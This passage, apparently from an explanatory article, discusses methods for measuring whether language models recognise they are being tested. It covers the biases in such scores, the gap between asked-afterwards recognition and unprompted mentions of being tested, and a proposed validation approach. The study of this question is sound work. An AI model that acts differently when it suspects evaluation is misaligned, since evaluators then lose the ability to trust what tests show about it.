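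The score also depends on which model wrote the conversation. Every model that Li and colleagues tested rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models, by 0.155 on average. Which model wrote the conversation explained 11% of the variance in scores for ordinary conversations. Mentioning evaluation in the question may also raise the scores. If it raised them all equally, the AUC wouldn't change, but the scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

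The more basic limitation is that this method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which may differ from what it considers while working. The § study cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Over the same two models, the rate of mentioning being tested without a prompt fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer's conclusion about whether awareness was rising or falling would therefore have depended on which measure they used.

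To check directly whether either method measures degrees of suspicion, a researcher could start with an ordinary request and add signs of a test one at a time. The score should rise as the signs accumulate and stay about the same when only the layout changes. The researcher would know what order the scores should follow without knowing how strongly the model believes it is being tested.
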